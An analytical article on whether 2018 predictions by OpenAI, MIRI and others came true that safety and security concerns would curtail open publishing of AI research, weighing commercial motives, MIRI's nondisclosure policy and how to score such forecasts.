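# Forecasts that safety and security concerns would end open publishing of AI research

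## What open publishing meant, and how a forecast about it can be scored

In AI research, open publishing means making results freely available in enough detail for others to check and build on them. It was the norm for most of the 2010s, even inside large companies. In 2018, two research organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area said in writing that they would publish less. OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory and later the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in its Charter that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of machines far more capable than people, began keeping most of its results private. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, called MIRI's move the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to the question of how open to be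 about dangerous work.

The leading AI companies later published less about how they build their systems, which seems to fit the 2018 statements. But by then they also had products to sell, which gave them another reason to keep quiet. A fair assessment has to start with what researchers shared before 2018, which was less than people tend to remember.

### Publishing habits before 2018

Free access to papers was the most firmly established part of open publishing. Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, and by the mid-2010s many of them were putting their papers on arXiv, a free online archive without peer review, before any conference had accepted them. Sutton and Gong (2017) checked papers from 63 selective computer science conferences against arXiv's records and found copies of 23% of the 2017 papers, up from 1% ten years earlier. The share was much higher at ICML,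 one of the main machine learning conferences, where 65% of the 2017 papers were on arXiv and authors had posted 48% before acceptance. These are undercounts, because Sutton and Gong required titles to match exactly and ignored papers on authors' own home pages. The shares were much lower at two broader AI conferences, 25% at AAAI and 18% at IJCAI, so the practice was more common in machine learning than in AI at large.

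Many researchers in the field strongly opposed charging readers for access to papers. In 2001 the editorial board of the *Machine Learning Journal* resigned together to start a free journal in its place. In April 2018, the month OpenAI published its Charter, researchers began signing a pledge not to write, review or edit for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal that would charge for access. Gizmodo counted well over 3,000 signatures, including some from staff at Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon.

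Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five leading conferences and checked a sample of its answers by hand. Of the papers that reported experiments, 13% pointed to open code in 2014. The share rose by about four percentage points a year up to 2018, the year of the Charter, which would put it at roughly 30% that year. By 2024 it had reached 69%. These figures overstate how much code was open, since a paper that linked to only part of its code counted the same as one that linked to all of it. Zhou, Brunke and Tao (2023), in *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*, also found a rise between 2016 and 2021. The most cited 1% of papers at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, consistently came with code, so the famous papers make the period look more open than it was.

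Company researchers took part in open publishing much as academics did. *NIPS 2016 & Research at Google* (Eck, 2016) announced that more than 280 Google employees would attend that year's NeurIPS (then called NIPS), with talks and posters of their own. But Fortune (2015) observed that while companies often shared their AI research in papers, commercial interests ultimately guided the work. Coakley and colleagues also found that, until 2017, papers by academics alone generally documented their code, data and experiments better than papers with a company author, though this reversed in 2018.

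### OpenAI's founding promise

OpenAI set out to be more open than this. On 11 December 2015, it announced that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", whether as papers, blog posts or code, and promised to share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015). In the same post, it warned that AI could do great damage if people built or used it incorrectly, but it did not connect that danger to publishing.

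OpenAI promised more in some legal documents than in others. Its certificate of incorporation, dated three days before the announcement and attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for the state of California, says only that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Its application for tax exemption, from September 2016, is firmer. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI told the US tax authority that it would regularly release its research results on its website and share its software under open-source licences. It also said that it intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property, so it was promising only to let others see and use the work.

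A softer version appeared in OpenAI's tax returns, where US nonprofits must describe their mission each year. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the descriptions for 2016 to 2024. The early wording ended with a wish to build AI as part of a larger community and to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". That sentence is missing from the return for 2018.

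The return covers 2018, but an OpenAI officer signed it on 15 November 2019, as the copy at Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* shows. The change could therefore reflect anything that had happened at the company up to then, well after the Charter. The form does not require an explanation, and OpenAI gave none there. The return still includes the aim of spreading AI's *benefits* as widely and evenly as possible, but no longer mentions sharing plans and capabilities. This is decent evidence that OpenAI had stopped describing itself as an open publisher by the end of 2019, but it does not show why.

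### What a lab can share or hold back

The labels "open" and "closed" are too coarse for defining open publishing or scoring forecasts about it. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, pointed out that people can decide separately whether to share papers, data and code. Krakovna thought papers and data were safer to share than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from them. The written description of a neural network often leaves out small settings that determine whether it works.

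GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, was open in some respects and closed in others. OpenAI posted a long paper on arXiv, free to all, with the model's design and its scores on dozens of tests. Outsiders could not download the model, but approved developers could use it in a private trial through an API, which let their programs send requests to the model on OpenAI's computers.

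| Component | What an outsider can do with it | GPT-3 in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Learn what the developer did and claims | Public |
| Method (design, size, training settings) | Try to build something similar | Largely public |
| Code | Repeat the training without guessing at details | Training code private |
| Training data | Look for errors and bias, or train another model | Main sources and proportions public, the collection itself private |
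| Weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) | Run and alter the model without the developer's permission | Private |
| Test results | Compare the model with others | Public |

The GPT-3 paper taught other labs a great deal about how to build such a model, so someone who cares about scientific understanding could fairly call GPT-3 open, but someone who wanted to check the results independently would call it closed. Other developers have done nearly the opposite, releasing a model's weights but not always its training code and data. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, a *Position* (2026) paper on conference research, attributes much of the recent progress in experimental machine learning to such models.

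Papers that a company decides not to write are harder to count than papers published without code, because they leave no public record. Krakovna warned as early as 2016 that outsiders would find it hard to verify how much of its technical work a company was sharing.

### Why a lab might withhold research

Two of the four recurring reasons for publishing less openly are concerns about misuse and acceleration. Misuse concern is the worry that someone will use a published result or model to do harm. Krakovna gave the extreme example of a developer releasing all the code of an AI with human-level general ability, which anyone with enough computing power could then run and which would be difficult to stop. Acceleration concern is the worry that a published result will bring dangerous AI sooner, whoever uses it. Axios reported that MIRI feared open publishing could speed progress towards a superintelligent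 machine that nobody controls.

A security concern is that rival states, spies or criminals might gain from what a lab publishes or fails to guard. For instance, a company might leave a training method out of a paper because a hostile government's laboratory would copy it. A commercial motive is the concern that competitors would profit from the research or that publishing it would hurt sales. Business Insider reported in December 2016, when Apple decided to let its AI researchers publish, that the company had traditionally kept its findings to itself as valuable intellectual property.

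These differences affect which results a lab will publish. A technique that halves the cost of training a model may be no use to a fraudster, so a lab worried only about misuse could publish it. A lab worried about acceleration would want to keep it private, because cheaper training speeds up AI development. A lab with a close competitor would also want to keep it private.

That last overlap is the main difficulty in explaining why publishing fell. Leaving the training method out of a paper hinders fraudsters, foreign laboratories and competitors alike, so outsiders can't tell from the omission which of them the company had in mind. The company's own explanation is of limited help, because safety sounds like a better reason than profit, and both may be true.

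### Forecasts, policies and advice

People who wrote about openness in those years switched freely between forecasts, policies and advice. A forecast is a claim that something will happen, and events can prove it wrong. A policy is a decision about one's own conduct. Its author can keep or break it, but it is not true or false the way a forecast is. Advice is a view about what people ought to do, and it can be good even if nobody follows it.

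The Charter's sentence about publishing is worded as a forecast, because OpenAI wrote that it *expected* to publish less. MIRI's rule that results stay internal unless someone explicitly decides to release them is a policy, and Krakovna's proposal that the leading AI companies draw up joint guidelines on openness is advice.

In practice, forecasts and policies can be hard to tell apart, because both use the word "will" and an organisation that predicts its own behaviour is close to announcing a plan. For example, Axios quoted the Charter's expectation and then reported Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, as saying that the organisation was in the early stages of fulfilling "the goal". Within the year, at least one reader had therefore read the prediction as a target. That reader may have been right, but an organisation needs much less foresight to meet its own target than to predict what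 other people will do.

### Four questions for scoring a forecast

Each forecast can be scored by asking whether publishing changed in the way predicted (direction), at the time predicted (timing) and for the reason given (cause). A fourth question is whether the change reached the people and kinds of research that the forecast covered (scope).

Suppose someone had forecast in 2018 that by 2023 fear of misuse would stop most frontier labs (the companies training the most capable general AI models of their time) from publishing their training methods. That forecast could be wrong about direction, timing, cause or scope. It is wrong about timing if the labs stop in 2025, about cause if they stop to protect sales, and about scope if only one of them stops. If they publish more than before, it is wrong about direction, and the other three criteria hardly matter. Real forecasts from the period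 are seldom specific enough to be tested on all four.

It is easiest to judge whether a forecast got the direction of change right. How much credit a correct forecast deserves depends on what a sensible person would have expected anyway. A correct forecast of less openness deserves more credit because the visible trend before 2018 was towards more. Code sharing was rising every year, thousands of researchers were signing a pledge in favour of free access, and even Apple had begun to publish.

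An undated forecast can't be scored fairly on timing. The Charter gives no date beyond "the future", so if OpenAI had still been publishing as freely as ever in 2026, a defender could have said that the reduction was yet to come. Because such a forecast can come true but can't be proved false by any date, a fair scorer gives credit for direction and leaves timing blank. The time the change took is still worth recording as a fact about the world, but it isn't evidence of the forecaster's skill.

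Judging whether safety or security concerns caused a lab to publish less requires asking whether its publishing would have fallen as far without them. If it would have, the forecast was right about the direction but wrong about the cause. The answer may well be a matter of degree, or differ between a company's weights and its papers. A forecast about "safety and security" together is easier to satisfy than one about misuse alone, because more kinds of event count in its favour.

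Whether a forecast proves correct can depend on whose publishing it covers. The Charter's forecast covers only OpenAI's own. Measured by the code in conference papers, the field as a whole became more open between 2018 and 2024, so a forecast of general closure would have failed on that measure over those years, even if every frontier lab had stopped publishing.

An organisation that expects research to close and then closes its own makes its forecast slightly more accurate, which complicates the evidence for all four answers. When MIRI stopped publishing most of its results, for example, one more organisation was publishing less. Breaking a norm can also make it easier for others to follow. Clark told Axios that MIRI's step was useful because the community would learn from its consequences, which suggests that other labs were watching. An author's own conduct therefore shows that the author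 was sincere, but evidence of foresight has to come mainly from organisations the author did not control, preferably including some that had never shared the author's worries.

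## What OpenAI and others predicted

OpenAI's forecast is part of the last sentence of its Charter. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI founder, had already expressed the idea behind it in a private email in January 2016, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the arguments for and against it that year. Other writers later predicted restrictions because of criminals or foreign spies. Several texts cited as forecasts of closure are analysis or advice.

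### The sentence in the Charter

The Charter sets out OpenAI's principles for pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI committed to providing public goods that would help society on the way to AGI, which at the time included "publishing most of our AI research". It expected "safety and security concerns" to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and to increase "the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research".

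OpenAI predicted that it would publish less, that safety and security concerns would be the cause, and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would matter more. It said it was then publishing "most" of its AI research, which gives a rough baseline for measuring the fall. The term "traditional publishing" is vaguer. It could mean conference papers, code or both, so a long paper that leaves out the training method might count as publishing or as a retreat from it.

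The Charter named only safety and security as reasons to publish less. Those reasons are broad, but they don't cover money, which OpenAI was clearly thinking about. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI said that it would need "substantial resources" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and stakeholders. OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had realised in early 2017 that AGI would cost billions of dollars a year, and that by the end of that year its leaders had decided to create a for-profit company. So OpenAI already expected to have investors when it published the Charter.

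OpenAI wrote that sharing safety research would become more important, but did not say that it would share more of it. A reader could still fairly take the statement as a promise to do so, because it appears in a paragraph about what OpenAI was committed to providing.

The Charter's forecast includes no date, amount, probability or trigger for publishing less, so a fall of any size would fit it. OpenAI was more specific elsewhere in the Charter, where it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that came close to AGI first. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger for doing so.

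### Sutskever's email

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, emailed Elon Musk, a co-founder and funder of OpenAI. Hassabis warned that open-sourcing AI would not "magically solve the safety problem" and might make the world more dangerous, and linked to a blog post called "Should AI Be Open?" Musk forwarded the message to colleagues. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the whole exchange from the court record of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

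Sutskever replied with a summary of the blog post's argument. If AI at some point begins to improve extremely fast (a "hard takeoff") and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever concluded that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup".

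The public learned of this in March 2024. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that Musk had sued OpenAI for becoming a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, and that OpenAI released the emails to show he had agreed to less openness. In the main text of its post, OpenAI ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment, which VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* includes.

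The email makes the Charter's forecast look a good deal more like a plan. Sutskever described an order of events, open first and less open later, and tied the change to OpenAI's own progress. Musk agreed, with two other founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, copied in. OpenAI also described the Charter as the strategy it had "refined over the past two years", which dates the start of that work to early 2016. But the email was a quick reply to a forwarded complaint, it set no threshold for closing, and nobody in the exchange made a decision. OpenAI's leaders seem to have intended to become less open at some point without having settled when, so "policy" would be too strong a word. OpenAI therefore deserves little credit for foreseeing the direction of its own publishing.

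The email is better evidence about the cause, because it gives a safety reason for secrecy years before OpenAI had much to sell. But for OpenAI's founders, keeping research from a dangerous developer was already partly the same as keeping it from a competitor. Anyone with an overwhelming amount of hardware would almost have to be a government or a very large company, and the founders had in mind Google, which owned Demis Hassabis's DeepMind. In September 2017, Sutskever wrote to Musk, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship".

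A lab that publishes to attract researchers has less reason to publish once it can attract them with money or fame, regardless of whether its research has become more dangerous. OpenAI did not mention this in its Charter.

### Bostrom's case for closing late

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) gave the fullest account of why a well-meaning lab might stop sharing its work. Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, thanked Hassabis, among others, for comments. By openness he mostly meant releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms. He thought the near-term effects were mostly good, because techniques would spread faster and more people could use them. He had doubts about openness in the period just before somebody builds a machine that far exceeds human abilities.

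He expected two problems to matter most then. The control problem was getting the machine to do what its developers intended, and the political problem was getting whoever controlled it to use it for the common good.

His central argument was that openness would make the race to develop AI closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in their computers and data, and more of them will be near the front. If some of the safety work takes six months and can only start when the AI is nearly finished, a developer that is a year ahead can stop to do it and keep its lead, but one that is two months ahead would lose its lead to a less careful developer. The same problem arises with a safety measure that hurts performance, such as one that makes the AI run a hundred times slower. Having more contenders also makes it more likely that at least one of them will go ahead without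 safeguards.

Bostrom used a small model to show why secrecy favours big groups, and therefore why openness brings more contenders into the race. Suppose that an AI needs *k* key ideas, and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. After *y* years, someone working alone has found a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all *k* with probability *p*^*k*. A closed group of *n* people has found a given idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), so it is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the lone researcher to have all *k*.

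That ratio grows quickly with the number of ideas. If *ry* is 0.1 and the group has ten members, the group is about 6.6 times as likely as the loner to find one idea, but about 290 times as likely to find three. If everybody publishes, each contender needs only the one idea that is still missing, and the group's advantage drops to about 6.6. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic. He also pointed out that where computing power is the bottleneck, publishing the ideas leaves whoever owns the most computers ahead.

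He gave less weight to MIRI's concern that openness would speed up AI progress, because he doubted that slightly more openness would change the overall speed by much. He accepted that faster progress would leave less time to prepare, and that safety researchers would gain less from the extra openness because they tended to share their work anyway.

One argument for openness was that it makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Musk had defended OpenAI on those grounds, saying that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom accepted the point about monopoly but doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check, since labs that share code may all build in the same flaw. He gave more weight to the value of outside scrutiny, because developers get plenty of objective feedback on their system's capability but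 much less on its safety, and so can fool themselves more easily about safety.

His conclusions therefore depended on what a lab was sharing. Openness about safety techniques seemed "unambiguously good", as long as it did not reveal too much else. He generally welcomed openness about goals and plans, because rivals who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to rush. Openness about capabilities would help governments prepare but might also intensify the race. His view on sharing algorithms and code depended on timing. If advanced AI was still far off, early openness would do little harm, because anything published early would have spread by the final stage anyway.

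A lab could therefore start open and close later, as Sutskever's email described. But Bostrom pointed out that if a lab can reverse its openness, nobody can rely on it as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main reasons to want openness.

Bostrom weighed closure but did not predict it. He also described how research might instead stay open, if openness became a norm or developers made commitments that were hard to back out of. In the 2017 version, published in the journal *Global Policy*, he again wrote that whether openness is desirable depends on complex trade-offs.

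A weakness of the racing argument is that a lead helps only if the leader uses it to work on safety. Bostrom remarked that most groups would probably think themselves exceptionally altruistic whether or not they were. A lab can use the argument to justify secrecy that mainly protects its own position.

Still, the resemblance to the Charter is close. In August 2016, Krakovna drew on Bostrom's paper to distinguish technical information, such as papers and code, from strategic information, such as goals and timelines. Sharing technical information could be harmful in the long run, while sharing strategic information was probably good in both the short and long run. OpenAI's expectation that it would do less traditional publishing, while sharing safety and policy work would become more valuable, roughly matches this distinction. It looks like a view that was already circulating among people who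 worried about advanced AI.

### Misuse and the wider field

The closest thing to a forecast about the whole field appeared two months before the Charter, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). The paper discusses the risk that criminals, terrorists and authoritarian governments would use AI for hacking, propaganda or drone attacks. Three of its 26 authors worked at OpenAI, including Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later helped found Anthropic.

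They expected attackers to become significantly more dangerous if open access to the latest research continued for another five years. But they also expected developers and regulators to notice, and predicted that "limitations on access to or malicious use of powerful AI technologies" would be "increasingly imposed". A serious attack or scandal might prompt these limits.

This is a real forecast because it concerns people the authors did not control. But it is loose, since a law against faked videos would fulfill it as well as a lab that stopped publishing. The five-year timeframe applies to the warning about attackers, not to this forecast. The authors also doubted that keeping code private would fully work, because a determined state could steal it.

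The report mostly raised questions about publishing. It described a scale of openness, from a vague account of an achievement, to an outline of the program, to full source code with a trained model and tutorials. The less a lab shares, the more skill and computing power an attacker needs to rebuild the system, but sharing less also slows honest researchers. The report suggested that labs might assess risks before publishing, share sensitive results only with trusted groups, or let customers use a system without seeing its technical details, much as OpenAI later did with its GPT-3 API.

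Brundage and colleagues also wrote that when AI researchers withheld results in 2018, it was usually for reasons of intellectual property. They warned against using misuse as an excuse "when the real motivation is about corporate competitiveness", and asked anyone who adopted new limits to explain them publicly so that others could judge. Three of the authors worked at OpenAI, which soon afterwards named only safety and security in its Charter as reasons to publish less. The authors said that they disagreed on many points, so the report does not show what each of them believed, but it does show that people at OpenAI were familiar with the commercial explanation when the Charter came out.

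Clark (2018) argued for caution in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, given to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 18 April with the text of the new Charter attached. Clark argued that traditional controls suited AI badly because it is software that spreads widely and runs on standard computers. Developers should instead adopt norms that made them "think twice before releasing something that can be trivially repurposed for negative uses". Clark recommended these norms but did not predict that anybody would adopt them. Clark also complained that makers of self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret as proprietary data, which made it hard for outsiders to measure progress.

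### Aschenbrenner on secrets and spies

By 2024 the argument had shifted to theft. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the approach of AGI. Its chapter "Lock Down the Labs" is about protecting both the weights of future models and "algorithmic secrets", the technical ideas needed to build them. He estimated that better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, so a few years of such ideas could be worth as much to China as ten or a hundred times more computing power.

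Aschenbrenner wrote that nearly everything had been public until a couple of years earlier, but that the leading labs "have stopped publishing their advances". He predicted that labs and countries would diverge far more because they could no longer read one another's methods. He also predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security. Eventually, he expected, the US government would find the situation unbearable and demand a crackdown, with vetted staff and isolated computers.

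Aschenbrenner's best example of a paper worth withholding came from physics. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not work. The Germans had no published result to check this against and turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner, following the historian Richard Rhodes, considered a decisive mistake. Withholding this one paper may have mattered a great deal, but Szilard and Fermi were keeping it from a known enemy during a war, and the secrecy helped only because Bothe had made an error.

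Aschenbrenner's description of the labs counts against the idea that they stopped publishing for fear of spies. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, that staff discussed them at parties in San Francisco, and that commercial interests won whenever they conflicted with security. A lab that stopped publishing because it feared Chinese intelligence would surely have tightened its security too. Withholding papers while security stayed this poor fits better with a wish to slow down competitors, although fear of misuse by people less capable than spies could also explain it. Aschenbrenner was arguing for a security crackdown, so he had reason to describe security as poor.

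His 24-month forecast ran out in June 2026, but it is hard to score because a successful theft of ideas might never become public. The review *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds that commercial deals and looser export controls ran against his expectations for the wider government response.

### What OpenAI's 2026 principles leave out

OpenAI published a new statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), on 26 April 2026. It lists democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of the five entries mentions publishing research or sharing it with other scientists. Altman neither repeated the Charter's expectation nor withdrew it, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June.

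In the new text, Altman writes that OpenAI may someday have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". This is the closest the text comes to discussing open publishing, but it concerns what users may do with OpenAI's products. He also called the company's earlier nervousness about releasing the weights of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, "a misplaced worry".

OpenAI still promises broad benefit, but it now plans to achieve this by giving as many people as possible access to AI systems. This is very close to what Sutskever said "open" meant in 2016. Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", so the silence about publishing is a little odd. OpenAI may simply have stopped considering publishing important enough to be a principle.

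### Forecasts with dates and numbers

Nobody appears to have made a dated, numerical forecast that safety or security concerns would reduce publishing. Forecasting sites asked some related questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked a crowd to predict how many AI publications five large technology companies would produce in 2020 for each machine learning research job they advertised. The figure had been 0.78 in 2017, 0.52 in 2018 and 0.73 in 2019. The crowd gave only a 4% chance that it would fall below 0.3, and it did not. The ratio is a poor measure of secrecy because it also falls when companies advertise more jobs.

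In the Manifold betting market *If OpenAI makes a transformer sized advancement in the next 5 years*, traders bet on whether the company would publish a paper within a year of a discovery as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which Google had published in full. The 20 traders put the chance at 45%, but the bet did not cover why OpenAI might refuse. It was also unclear what counted as publishing. The rules called for a paper that would help others replicate the method, while a reply in the comments suggested that a report without enough detail for that would still count.

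Two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus are less directly relevant. Metaculus' *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* (2020) drew an estimate of 7,121 papers on arXiv between 2021 and 2026, which relates to how much safety research the whole field shares. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked about the release of open-source frontier AI models rather than the publishing of research, and their question resolved "no" for 2024 and "yes" for 2025.

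Of all these predictions, only OpenAI's states that publishing will fall and gives safety and security as the reason.

| Date | Author | Claim | Stated cause | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Sutskever, in a private email | It will make sense for OpenAI to be less open | Someone unscrupulous could build an unsafe AI | None, only "as we get closer" to AI |
| February 2018 | Brundage and colleagues | Limits on access to powerful AI, or on its malicious use, will increase | Developers and regulators will see how easily others can misuse it | None for the limits |
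| April 2018 | OpenAI | OpenAI will publish less, and sharing safety, policy and standards research will matter more | Safety and security concerns | None |
| 2020 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 4% chance of fewer than 0.3 AI publications per research job advertised at five companies | None | 2020 |
| Undated, closes in 2028 | Manifold | 45% chance that OpenAI would publish a transformer-sized advance | None | Within a year of the discovery |
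| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness | Key breakthroughs will leak to China, and the US government will later impose strict secrecy | Espionage by rival states | 12 to 24 months for the leak, none for the crackdown |

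## MIRI's decision to keep its research private by default

On 22 November 2018, seven months after OpenAI published its Charter, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private from then on. MIRI said it feared speeding up AI, but it also gave reasons that had little to do with danger.

### What the policy covered

In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, MIRI called most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". It would usually release a result only for a specific benefit to safety. MIRI described no committee or procedure for deciding this. It wanted to keep the option of sharing a finding with a few other careful groups instead of the whole world.

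The most important work that MIRI kept private was a programme it had begun in 2017. Its researchers were looking for new foundations for optimisation, the process by which a machine searches for good solutions. They wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that produces modern neural networks, and they wanted people to be able to understand and direct the resulting systems from the start. MIRI disclosed these broad themes and said that it wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell, but it gave no technical details.

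MIRI still published some of its work. Its largest publication of 2018 was "Embedded Agency", by the MIRI researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, about how to describe good reasoning by an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Unlike a chess program, which is outside its board, a real machine is smaller than its surroundings and may have to reason about itself. MIRI also continued to publish on decision theory, and its researchers worked with outsiders on "Risks from Learned Optimization", a paper about trained systems that end up pursuing goals of their own.

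Garrabrant had predicted how much progress MIRI's published work would show in five areas during 2018. In its review of that year, MIRI reported that the published work matched the prediction in two areas and fell short in three, and that more of the research had been private than Garrabrant had assumed. MIRI then stopped making such predictions because it could not tell what it would disclose. Outsiders thus lost one of the few ways to check MIRI's progress against its expectations.

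### Soares's reasons

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, signed the 2018 explanation, though other staff wrote parts of it. He described MIRI's work as "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. As an example, he said that the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student today can learn the concepts that resolved the confusion.

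MIRI's safety reason for secrecy was that clear concepts might speed up the wrong AI project. A good theory of how to aim a powerful machine at a chosen goal could also show other developers how to build one, whether or not they cared about aiming it.

Before the new policy in 2018, MIRI published its research by default, but it was already checking results for danger first. Anna Salamon, a member of its board, recalled that it had tried "paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved, and Salamon pointed out that it had no practical engineering in it.

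One practical reason was that writing papers took time away from working out how to make AGI safe, and Soares thought AGI might arrive before anyone knew how. He also doubted that early write-ups helped readers much. Michael Faraday wrote hundreds of pages of notes on electricity and magnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could safely skip the notes and wait for the equations, and Soares regarded MIRI's work at the time as notes at best. Machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction, and people who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had written them.

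He added that researchers concentrate better when they aren't imagining how their work will look to strangers, and compared this with start-ups that work in secret at first. But he did not consider this a major reason on its own.

One reason was partly practical and partly about safety. Soares reported that MIRI's researchers, himself included, flinched away from ideas before they had thought through how those ideas might affect AI capabilities. When MIRI set up closed rooms and retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, the researchers said they could think more freely. This benefit was practical, but it existed only because they were afraid of causing harm, so a group without that fear would have gained much less from privacy.

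It is hard to say how much each reason contributed to the secrecy, and Soares's own account includes a result that went unpublished because writing it up was a low priority. While working on the new programme, he had solved the original version of an older MIRI problem about "tiling agents", which concerns how a machine can trust the successors it builds. He wrote that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually", explaining that he was not putting much time into papers. He mentioned no danger in the result. MIRI's review of 2018 still listed the paper as forthcoming.

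### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares used two pieces of mathematics to show how differently a safety insight might turn out. The first was interval arithmetic. An ordinary program takes the square root of 4 and returns 2, even if the 4 came from a measurement and the true value might lie anywhere between 3.9 and 4.1. Interval arithmetic takes both limits as input and returns limits for the answer, in this case about 1.97 and 2.03. Developing it took careful thought about rounding errors, and it guarantees that the error is no larger than stated, but it doesn't make the calculation any faster. Soares wrote that if MIRI's insights were like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible, since they would make AI safer without making it more powerful.

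His other example was probability theory. Probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still think about their algorithms in those terms. But probability theory alone can't pick out photographs of cats, and a programmer can build a neural network that does so without thinking much about probability. Someone judging the early theory by its immediate uses would have seen no connection to image recognition. If MIRI's insights were like this, publishing them might do harm that might not be visible at the time.

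Soares thought nobody could tell in advance which kind an insight would be, because the value of a basic concept lies mostly in the later ideas it makes possible, which might take five or ten years to appear. He was also looking for concepts that described how optimisation works, and the better they were, the more likely they were to be useful to anyone building an optimiser. He therefore wanted to delay releases, possibly for a very long time. MIRI would know more if it published later, and it could not undo a publication.

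He saw that the later MIRI published, the less time others would have to build on its work, and the more likely they were to waste effort duplicating it.

Soares's argument also depended on AGI being some way off. If existing deep learning methods were already close to AGI, MIRI's theories would have no time to influence capabilities research, and would matter mostly through being used directly to make those systems safe. Soares accepted this, but people at MIRI disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if it was close.

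The argument's weak point is that it has no natural limit. Almost any basic research might lead to something dangerous in ten years, including much of what university mathematicians publish. If nobody can predict the consequences of an insight, it is also unclear what MIRI would have to learn before it could release one with confidence. The policy allowed release where there was a specific benefit to safety, but such a benefit is hard to specify for early theoretical work.

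### Costs and objections

Soares expected the policy to have serious drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, because fewer people would have tried working with it. It would get less criticism from visitors and scientists elsewhere. Prospective donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support. Outside researchers would lose ideas that might have helped them, collaborations on the new programme would suffer, and keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships. MIRI planned to work hard to offset the damage to recruitment, and Soares wasn't very worried about slowing down outside researchers. He expected MIRI to suffer the other drawbacks in full.

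These drawbacks had kept MIRI from making its research private years earlier. By 2018 it was less short of money and no longer considered outreach its particular strength, since many other people were now trying to interest scientists in AI safety.

Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, in a post titled *On MIRI's new research directions*. Donald Hobson objected there that the policy ignored future trainees. He argued that someone who might join MIRI in five years would want to read its work now, to find out whether they had the ability and start thinking along the right lines. Hobson suggested posting rough scraps once MIRI was confident they were safe, since dedicated readers would tolerate the lack of polish. That would address the complaint that papers take time to write, but not the complaint that nobody can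 tell what is safe.

A doctoral student working on related problems said it would be frustrating to spend a dissertation duplicating what MIRI already knew, but accepted that the policy might still be right. John Maxwell argued for having several independent safety teams, comparing this to having three teams write the same spacecraft software so that they don't all make the same mistake. His argument makes duplicated work less of a concern, but someone eventually has to compare the results, and secrecy prevents that.

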